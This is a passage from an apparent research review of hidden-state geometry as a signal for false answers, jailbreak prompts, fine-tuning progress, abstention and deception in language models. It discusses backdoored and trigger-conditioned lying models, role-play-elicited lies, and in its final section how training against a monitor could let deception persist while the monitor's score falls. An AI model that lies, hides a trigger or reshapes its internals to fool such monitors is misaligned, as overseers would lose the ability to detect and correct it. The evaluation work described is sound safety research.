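The labels in these tests can also mark long answers as errors even when they are correct. Yin and colleagues labelled an answer true if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.5. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that the answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. The score usually combines that sequence's share of the answer (precision) with its share of the reference (recall). If the reference is "James Coburn" and the answer is a correct sentence of n words containing that name, the combined score is 4/(n + 2), which falls below 0.5 once the sentence has seven words. A detector that responds to length would then seem to detect falsehood. Yin and colleagues report that their results held with other labels, though labels based on word overlap generally share this weakness.

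*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the effect of the labels by relabelling the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to about 11,600 questions. On one set of questions, effective rank had an AUROC of 0.925 for Mistral with ROUGE labels. The AUROC fell to 0.678 with labels from GPT-4o mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The new labels agreed much better with human judgment on a sample of 200 answers, chosen to include cases where the two kinds of label conflicted. With the new labels, the log-determinant score from *LLM-Check* had an average AUROC of only 0.52 for Llama and 0.54 for Mistral.

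Since wrong answers tended to be longer, the study then used answer length itself to detect them. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three sets of questions, using the new labels and prompts with worked examples. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states of ten sampled answers differ.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
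| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among the ten | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Effective rank beat answer length by less than 0.01 in both models. Its correlation with length was 0.76 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral, so the two largely contain the same information. Eigenscore correlated with length even more strongly (0.83 and 0.89), and for Mistral it did worse than the average length of ten answers.

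Geometry may still add information beyond length, since a score that correlates with length at 0.8 can carry some of its own. The study compared the detectors with length but did not combine them with it. The study also labeled refusals as errors. In a task that asks for a name or a date, a refusal is likely to be longer than an ordinary answer, so length may have detected refusals as well as false statements.

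### The D-Score

Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, proposed a simpler measure, the number of singular values that are not much smaller than the largest:

D = number of singular values with σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ.

If the singular values are 10, 6, 3 and 1 and τ is 5, then D is 3. The paper suggests that when a text contradicts information the model has, the hidden states represent both the claim and signs of the conflict, which adds directions. It proves that D rises by at least q if the conflict adds q directions that are strong enough and perpendicular to those already in use. The proof doesn't show that false claims have this effect on a real model.

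| Collection | Measure | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA-Annotation | D-Score | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| FAVA-Annotation | Hidden score | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| RAGTruth (summaries of news articles) | D-Score | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| RAGTruth (summaries of news articles) | Hidden score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The D-Score beat the hidden score in every case, and beat perplexity where Raimondi and colleagues compared the two. Their tables omit the attention score, for which Sriramanan and colleagues had reported 0.72, 0.68 and 0.72 on FAVA-Annotation with the same three models. Raimondi and colleagues also used the best-performing layer for each model, although they recommend choosing it on separate data in real use. The figures for the probability-based measures also need checking. In both papers, each measure's AUROC on FAVA-Annotation is identical for Llama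 2 and Llama 3 to two decimal places (in percentage points), which is very unlikely to happen by chance with two different models.

D can't exceed the number of tokens, and Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that long, varied or complex texts could raise it without containing anything false. They recommend calibrating the score separately for different lengths, but don't report results by length or use length as a baseline. Given how well length did in *The Illusion of Progress*, an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.67 is weak evidence that the D-Score detects falsehood.

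### Hidden states against the model's own probabilities

A detector that reads hidden states is useful only if it finds errors that the model's output doesn't reveal. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a measure that uses labelled examples. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right answer, then averaged the differences to get a direction. A new answer's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction. This score depends on the hidden state's position, whereas the hidden score and the D-Score depend on the shape of a cloud of hidden states.

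The direction seemed to contain far more information about which answers were correct than the output did. Across five models, the researchers got four-option science questions right 45 to 80% of the time when they picked the answer furthest along the direction, and 35 to 48% of the time when they picked the one with the highest average log probability per token. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, using the direction raised accuracy from 29–40% to 72–81%.

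However, the output baseline was weak. It scored each answer separately, without showing the model all four options together, and its accuracy was below 50%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The large gain on TruthfulQA may be due to writing style. Marín found that a classifier could separate true from false TruthfulQA answers in sentence-encoder vectors with an AUROC of 0.73, and attributed this to true answers being longer and more cautious. Measures that didn't learn this difference in style did no better than guessing, or favoured the false answers. A direction fitted to 50 TruthfulQA questions could capture the same difference. One fitted to science questions improved three small models' accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 percentage points, compared with about 38 to 45 for one fitted to TruthfulQA. It also lowered their accuracy at choosing the most plausible end of a sentence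 by 11 to 27 points.

The direction didn't help with text a model wrote freely either. Armstrong and colleagues let a model write five answers to each trivia question and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% from taking the model's most likely answer. Picking a correct answer whenever one of the five was correct would have given 46.7%.

Hidden states can still improve predictions over a good output baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compared predictors trained on output information alone with predictors trained on output information plus hidden states. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task where the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004, partly because the baseline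 was already close to perfect. All four gains were statistically significant. But these predictors were trained on labelled data and used the full hidden state, so a single number describing its geometry would probably add less.

### Confidence, correctness and honesty

A detector of "truth" could be responding to confidence, correctness or honesty. Confidence is how strongly the model favours its answer. Correctness is whether the answer agrees with the facts. Honesty is whether the answer matches the information the model has, even if that information is wrong.

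Geometry is plausibly linked to confidence, since intrinsic dimension rises with average surprisal in at least some collections of text. The tests of false answers provide little direct evidence of this link. Yeats and colleagues use "confidence" to mean the presence of a word like "probably", but a model can assign high probability to an answer that contains such a word. If a measure does track confidence, it will detect only the errors that the model makes with low confidence.

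Raimondi and colleagues came closest to separating confidence from correctness. They asked each model whether the passages contained false claims, then dropped the false passages that the model had failed to flag. The D-Score's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for Llama 3, but only from 0.64 to 0.65 for Vicuna, and it stayed at 0.63 for Llama 2. The score may therefore depend on whether the model detects an error, but the evidence comes mainly from one model and 118 passages.

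Nearly all these studies tested correctness, and there is reason to expect hidden states to predict it poorly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its hidden states must encode that, whereas correctness depends on the outside world and the model need not represent it. In its tests, a probe trained on hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline built from features of the prompt, such as the question's category, and 2.5 points worse on obscure topics, but both differences are within the noise.

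Testing honesty requires cases where the model has the right answer but doesn't give it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) looked for such cases with a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. The wrong positions were the right answers to other puzzles, so the position alone didn't reveal whether it was correct. On short paths, a probe on the hidden states scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59, so the hidden states contained information that the output didn't show. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58 and the output 0.54. When models wrote their answers freely, ten simple features of the visible text did at least as well as probes.

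Information may be missing from the output because the model failed to use it, so its absence doesn't show that the model lied. None of the studies of intrinsic dimension, the hidden score, matrix entropy or the D-Score recorded a model's hidden states while it deliberately gave a false answer. They also used models with at most 13 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024. A test of honesty could have a current model give the same false answer in the same words, once by mistake and once because it had a reason to deceive. Since the answers would match in length and wording, any difference in geometry would have to come from the context or from what the model did with it.

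## Using geometry to monitor prompts and training

A detector of false answers checks text that a model has already written. Researchers have also tried using geometric measures to catch malicious prompts before the model responds, to notice when training is going wrong, and to decide when a model should decline to answer.

### A classifier for malicious prompts

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. To detect them, Viswanathan and colleagues ran prompts through Llama 3 8B, estimated the intrinsic dimension of the prompt-level cloud at every layer, and trained a logistic regression on those estimates. They used three public collections, which they call Malicious, Jailbreak and Attack, and kept only texts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. Half the texts were attacks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They trained the classifier on 80% of each collection and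 tested it on the rest.

They compared it with two guard models (language models trained to flag unsafe text) and with a second classifier that used the average entropy of the tuned lens's provisional predictions at each layer.

| Collection | ShieldGemma | Llama Guard | Tuned-lens entropy | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 58% | 64% | 96% | 94% |
| Jailbreak | 52% | 53% | 65% | 92% |
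| Attack | 67% | 80% | 98% | 90% |

The comparison with the guard models favors the classifier, which learned from thousands of examples from the same collection, while the guard models had to apply general safety rules to data they weren't trained on. A prompt that tries to override a model's instructions without requesting anything harmful may not break those rules.

Tuned-lens entropy did better than intrinsic dimension on two of the three collections. This fits the link between dimension and uncertainty, and it suggests that both classifiers may respond to how predictable a text is. Predictability depends on the style of a text as much as on the intent behind it.

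Viswanathan and colleagues repeated the test on shorter prompts. Each cell gives the accuracy with intrinsic dimension, then with entropy.

| Tokens | Malicious | Jailbreak | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 79% / 97% | 60% / 94% | 89% / 96% |
| 200–300 | 85% / 98% | 68% / 93% | 89% / 97% |
| 300–400 | 87% / 97% | 59% / 88% | 89% / 97% |
| 400–500 | 91% / 97% | 68% / 98% | 88% / 97% |
| 500–600 | 97% / 92% | no result | 97% / 88% |

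Entropy does better than intrinsic dimension in every comparison below 500 tokens. In the last row, intrinsic dimension does better, and the two Attack values are the same as in the row above but in reverse order, as would happen if someone had swapped the columns. Swapping the Jailbreak figures in the first table, 65% for entropy and 92% for dimension, would also make them much more consistent with the results for shorter prompts. If both results are errors, intrinsic dimension reached only 65% on Jailbreak even with long prompts. Whichever method the 65% belongs to, it contradicts the paper's text, which reports 90 to 95% for both methods on every collection.

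Among prompts of 400 to 500 tokens, the longest has only a quarter more tokens than the shortest, yet intrinsic dimension still reached 91% accuracy on Malicious and 88% on Attack. Differences in length therefore can't explain most of the accuracy on those two collections.

The classifier's accuracy might reflect differences in where the texts came from. The Attack collection contained only attacks, so Viswanathan and colleagues took its harmless texts from the Pile. A classifier could do well on this data by distinguishing chatbot instructions from web pages, papers and code. The researchers didn't compare theirs with one trained on ordinary text statistics, which would show how easy that distinction is.

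Their transfer tests address this objection more directly. They trained a classifier on one collection, using only the first 15 layers, and tested it on the other two. They describe transfer as robust, particularly after training on Malicious or Attack. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, because a classifier that had only learned to recognize the Pile should fail on collections whose harmless texts come from elsewhere. But all three collections could share some other difference between attacks and harmless texts, such as elaborate role-play, and the classifier could then transfer without detecting malice.

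*False Sense of Security* (2025) trained supervised probes to detect malicious prompts and found that they were more than 98% accurate on data similar to their training data. On other datasets, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, in some cases to almost zero. High accuracy on familiar datasets is therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect malicious prompts in new ones.

Even if the classifier's accuracy held up on new data, it might be too low for routine use. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is malicious and the classifier correctly labels 92% of malicious prompts and 92% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would flag 92 of the 100 malicious ones and 7,992 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. It could still serve as a first filter to decide which prompts get a check that takes more time or compute.

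### Local dimension during fine-tuning

Monitoring training is easier in one respect, because it compares a model with earlier versions of itself, so differences between architectures don't matter. *Less is More* used clouds of up to 60,000 token hidden states from thousands of texts, applied TwoNN to each token's neighbourhood (usually its 128 nearest neighbours), and averaged the results. The paper proposes, as a rule of thumb, that a falling average accompanies and predicts better performance.

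In the first experiment, fine-tuning RoBERTa on a collection of dialogues lowered the local dimension of dialogues it hadn't trained on by 1.19 standard deviations, but changed that of Reddit comments and Wikipedia text by 0.1 or less. So the fall is specific to the kind of text used in training, which might help someone work out what a model was fine-tuned on.

Three other experiments followed the dimension over the course of training:

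| Task and model | Local dimension | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 197, two-layer transformer | Rose, then fell only in runs that generalized | Accuracy on new sums rose as the dimension fell |
| Tracking a user's requests in a dialogue, RoBERTa | Fell, then levelled off after about 25,000 batches | Accuracy levelled off at about the same time |
| Recognizing emotions, BERT | Fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in one pass through the data, then rose to about 8 | Loss on new data rose after the first pass |

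In the addition task, the models soon got nearly every training example right, including those that never learned to add new numbers. Training accuracy therefore didn't distinguish these models from the ones that generalized, but the dimension did, even when measured only on training examples. In models trained on 10 or 15% of all possible sums, the dimension rose and then stayed roughly flat. In models trained on more, it fell, and the models generalized.

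The dialogue task provides the best evidence for practical use. The loss on new data reached its minimum after 7,500 batches, which would normally be a reason to stop training, but accuracy kept improving and dimension kept falling long after that.

"Predicts" is a strong word for these results, though. In the addition task, the fall coincided with the improvement rather than preceding it. The emotion task is less clear-cut than the table suggests, because the average score, with every emotion weighted equally, kept rising for about three passes while the dimension was already going up. The rule also doesn't hold everywhere. Yin and colleagues found that dimension tended to rise as accuracy improved during instruction tuning, although they measured a different cloud.

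The models were small and are now old, and the largest was GPT-2 Medium. The results have a further limit for oversight, because the researchers measured performance in all three tasks by their own scoring. A model that learns to exploit a flaw in its grading also scores better, and nothing in these experiments suggests that its dimension would behave differently.

### Abstaining from unreliable answers

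A model could also use geometry to decide when to say "I don't know". Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, give each answer an uncertainty score and withhold those above a threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of questions with known answers, so that the model responds to a chosen share of questions. The accuracy of the remaining answers follows from Bayes' rule:

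P(correct | answered) = P(answered | correct) · P(correct) / P(answered).

If the model would get half of all questions right but answers only 60% of them, including 80% of those it would get right, then 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 67% of its answers are correct. A better uncertainty score raises this percentage by keeping more of the correct answers.

The geometric part of the score describes how a token's hidden state changes from layer to layer. It uses four kinds of signal: how much the MLP step contributes, how far each step rotates the hidden state, and the angles between the hidden state and two average directions, one from questions the model answered correctly and one from questions it got wrong. A 28-layer model yields 220 such numbers per token.

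Xu and colleagues then measure how far a token's signals x lie from those of correct answers, using the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average of the reference signals and Σ their covariance matrix. It counts a deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. A deviation of 3 counts as 3 where the standard deviation is 1, but only as 0.3 where it is 10. They compute the same distance from incorrect answers, and a model built from decision trees combines both distances with the token's probability.

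With Gemma 3 4B, the method had the highest AUROC on all six sets of questions:

| Questions | Geometric method | Best of eight other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Simple facts | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Science | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| School mathematics | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Common sense | 0.72 | 0.71 |

On average, 75% of the answers it let through were correct, the highest of any method tested. Scrambling any one of the four kinds of signal reduced performance by about the same amount, so deviation from the usual directions is only part of the reason it works.

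The method's advantage may come more from labels than from geometry. It learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, whereas the other methods used no labels in their original form. Xu and colleagues also trained a calibrator on top of seven of those methods. This often made them worse, but each method gave the calibrator only a single number to use. A linear probe trained on the same labelled answers would be a fairer baseline, but the comparison doesn't include one.

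They also did not test unfamiliar inputs in the ordinary sense. The questions they call "out-of-distribution" are wrongly answered ones from the same collections as the rest. The accuracy guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the sample used to set the threshold. Unfamiliar questions break that assumption, and they are also where a reason to abstain would be most useful.

### Anomalies in models with planted quirks

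Anomaly detection needs only examples of normal behaviour, which is useful because an overseer worried about a hidden objective usually has no examples of it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They fitted the detectors only on easy, normal examples, then tested whether the detectors could identify when the models were using the faulty rule on hard examples.

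The Mahalanobis distance of the hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama, but results varied widely between tasks. AUROC was often close to perfect on arithmetic. For Llama, the average over all detectors was 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on sentiment, although the model had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on both tasks.

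An earlier version of the experiment used only one name for each mode, so detectors could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names per mode, detection got worse or failed to improve on every task except modular addition.

They also tried a supervised probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. It scored 0.64 on Mistral, well below the distance measure. But its training data contained none of the planted quirks, so this result doesn't show that unsupervised methods beat a probe trained on the quirks. Detection generally worked best where the hidden states of the two modes were far apart along a straight line, and a linear probe with suitable labels should also do well there.

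The Mahalanobis distance depends on where a hidden state lies, not on the shape of a cloud of states. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) studies shape, using persistent homology on models of up to 80 billion parameters. It compares normal models with models trained to hide their abilities until a trigger appears, and reports that the topological differences help interpret what this training changed.

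### Tests on deception

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, claims the most impressive results for a label-free measure. It uses residual rank, which is the share of the singular values' total that lies outside the eight largest:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

One hypothesis is that lying about a known fact takes more directions in a model's hidden states, because the model has to represent both the truth and the lie. Nyoma trained GPT-2 models to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and trained separate models to give the same wrong answers without a trigger. In GPT-2 Small, residual rank was 0.165 for the triggered lies, 0.076 for honest answers and 0.077 for wrong answers from the models that had never learned the truth.

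The trigger itself could produce this pattern because it adds tokens only to the prompts for the triggered lies. These prompts are very short, so a few extra tokens could noticeably change the residual rank. If all singular values were equal, a text of n tokens would have a residual rank of 1 − 8/n, which is 0.20 for 10 tokens and 0.33 for 12. Adding an equally long but meaningless word to the other prompts would test this explanation.

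Nyoma used role-play instructions to elicit lies from three instruction-trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. Residual rank was higher for the lie than for the honest answer on all 92 facts. The role-play prompts were longer, so in one model Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repeated copies of "Note:" until the lengths matched. Residual rank for honest answers rose from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for lies, and the two groups remained perfectly separate. Repeated filler is a weak control because near-identical tokens add few new directions, while a role-play instruction of the same length contains varied words.

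A bluffing game offered a better comparison, with prompts of similar length. The model had to make the user believe something false in one version and help a teammate in the other. All 35 lies, from two models, had a higher residual rank than the matching truthful answers. But the lies and truthful answers always came with different instructions, and a small constant difference between the instructions would be enough to produce this result. Cases in which a model received the bluffing instructions but told the truth would help separate the effect of lying from that of the prompt's wording.

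In *Curved Inference II*, Manson (2025) measured how far hidden states move and how sharply they turn through the layers, and added the two into a "surface area". Two small models answered prompts that put them under pressure to hide something, and three other language models judged how open the answers were. For Llama 3.2 3B, the surface area differed significantly between open and evasive answers under all five kinds of prompt. For Gemma 3 1B, the results were mixed. On the "honest" prompts, the difference became significant (p = 0.048) only after Manson dropped the answers on which the judges disagreed, and 60 of the remaining 63 answers fell into the same category, so the comparison rests on the other three. Explanatory answers are also probably longer than evasive ones, and summing over more tokens would itself increase the surface area.

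*Think Before You Lie*, a Google DeepMind study by Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive option in everyday dilemmas. Deceptive choices changed more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the question, sampled again or added noise to the hidden states. In Gemma 3 12B, pairs of dishonest responses had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.94 for honest pairs. The researchers conclude that deception occupies smaller, less stable regions of the hidden-state space.

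Part of the instability may be due to the rarity of deceptive choices, since the models preferred honesty about 80% of the time. If every fresh sample had an 80% chance of being honest, resampling would reverse a deceptive first choice 80% of the time and an honest one 20% of the time, even with no difference in geometry. The study set out to explain behaviour, and a gap between two averages doesn't show how well similarity would work as a detector.

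None of these experiments on deception provides a clean comparison with a supervised linear probe. Manson predicts that linear probes would fail on deception that arises naturally, but cites earlier work in which such probes detected planted deception with more than 99% accuracy. Nyoma's linear probe had an AUROC of 1.00 when trained on lies about one subject and tested on another. Residual rank scored the same, so this test doesn't show which method is better. All those lies shared a role-play template, and the probe's average fell to 0.82 when both the template and the model family changed. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to apply both to the same answers, with honest and deceptive prompts that match in wording as well as length.

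### Training against the monitor

In all of these deception tests, the models had no training that would teach them to avoid detection. Suppose a developer adds a monitor's score to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = task loss + λ · monitor score.

Training can lower the monitor's score by removing the unwanted behaviour, or by keeping the behaviour and changing only what the monitor measures. If the behaviour also helps with the task, the second solution has the lower total loss. A correlation observed beforehand does not prevent this, because it describes hidden states that developed when the training loss did not include the monitor's score.

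Residual rank shows how easy the second solution could be. Suppose the eight largest singular values for a lie add up to 70 and the rest add up to 30, giving a residual rank of 0.30, while honest answers typically score 0.20. Increasing the largest singular value by 50 lowers the lie's score to 30/150 = 0.20 without removing any of the directions that carried the evidence. Intrinsic dimension has a similar weakness, since a layer can shrink the differences that reveal a lie until they no longer affect which points are neighbours, and a later layer can enlarge them again.

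Earlier experiments suggest that the geometry of hidden states can change with little effect on a model's performance. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found this when they changed the size of massive activations, and Rudman and Eickhoff found it when they made hidden states less isotropic.

The same problem can arise without a penalty in the loss. Suppose 20 out of 100 training runs produce a deceptive model, and the monitor catches 18 of them. Discarding those 18 makes deception rarer, but the monitor can't detect the two deceptive models that remain, so running it on them again would only give the developer false reassurance.

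Nyoma tested concealment by telling models to make their lies sound natural, and the lies remained perfectly distinguishable from truthful answers. But an instruction leaves the weights unchanged, and a model has no access to its own residual rank. Nyoma leaves open the harder case of whether a model can learn to suppress the signal when training penalizes it. Testing this would require applying that penalty and then checking by other means whether the model still lies.

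Supervised probes are subject to the same pressure. Their one advantage over measures with a fixed formula is that researchers can retrain them after the hidden states change, provided there are still reliable examples of deception to train on.
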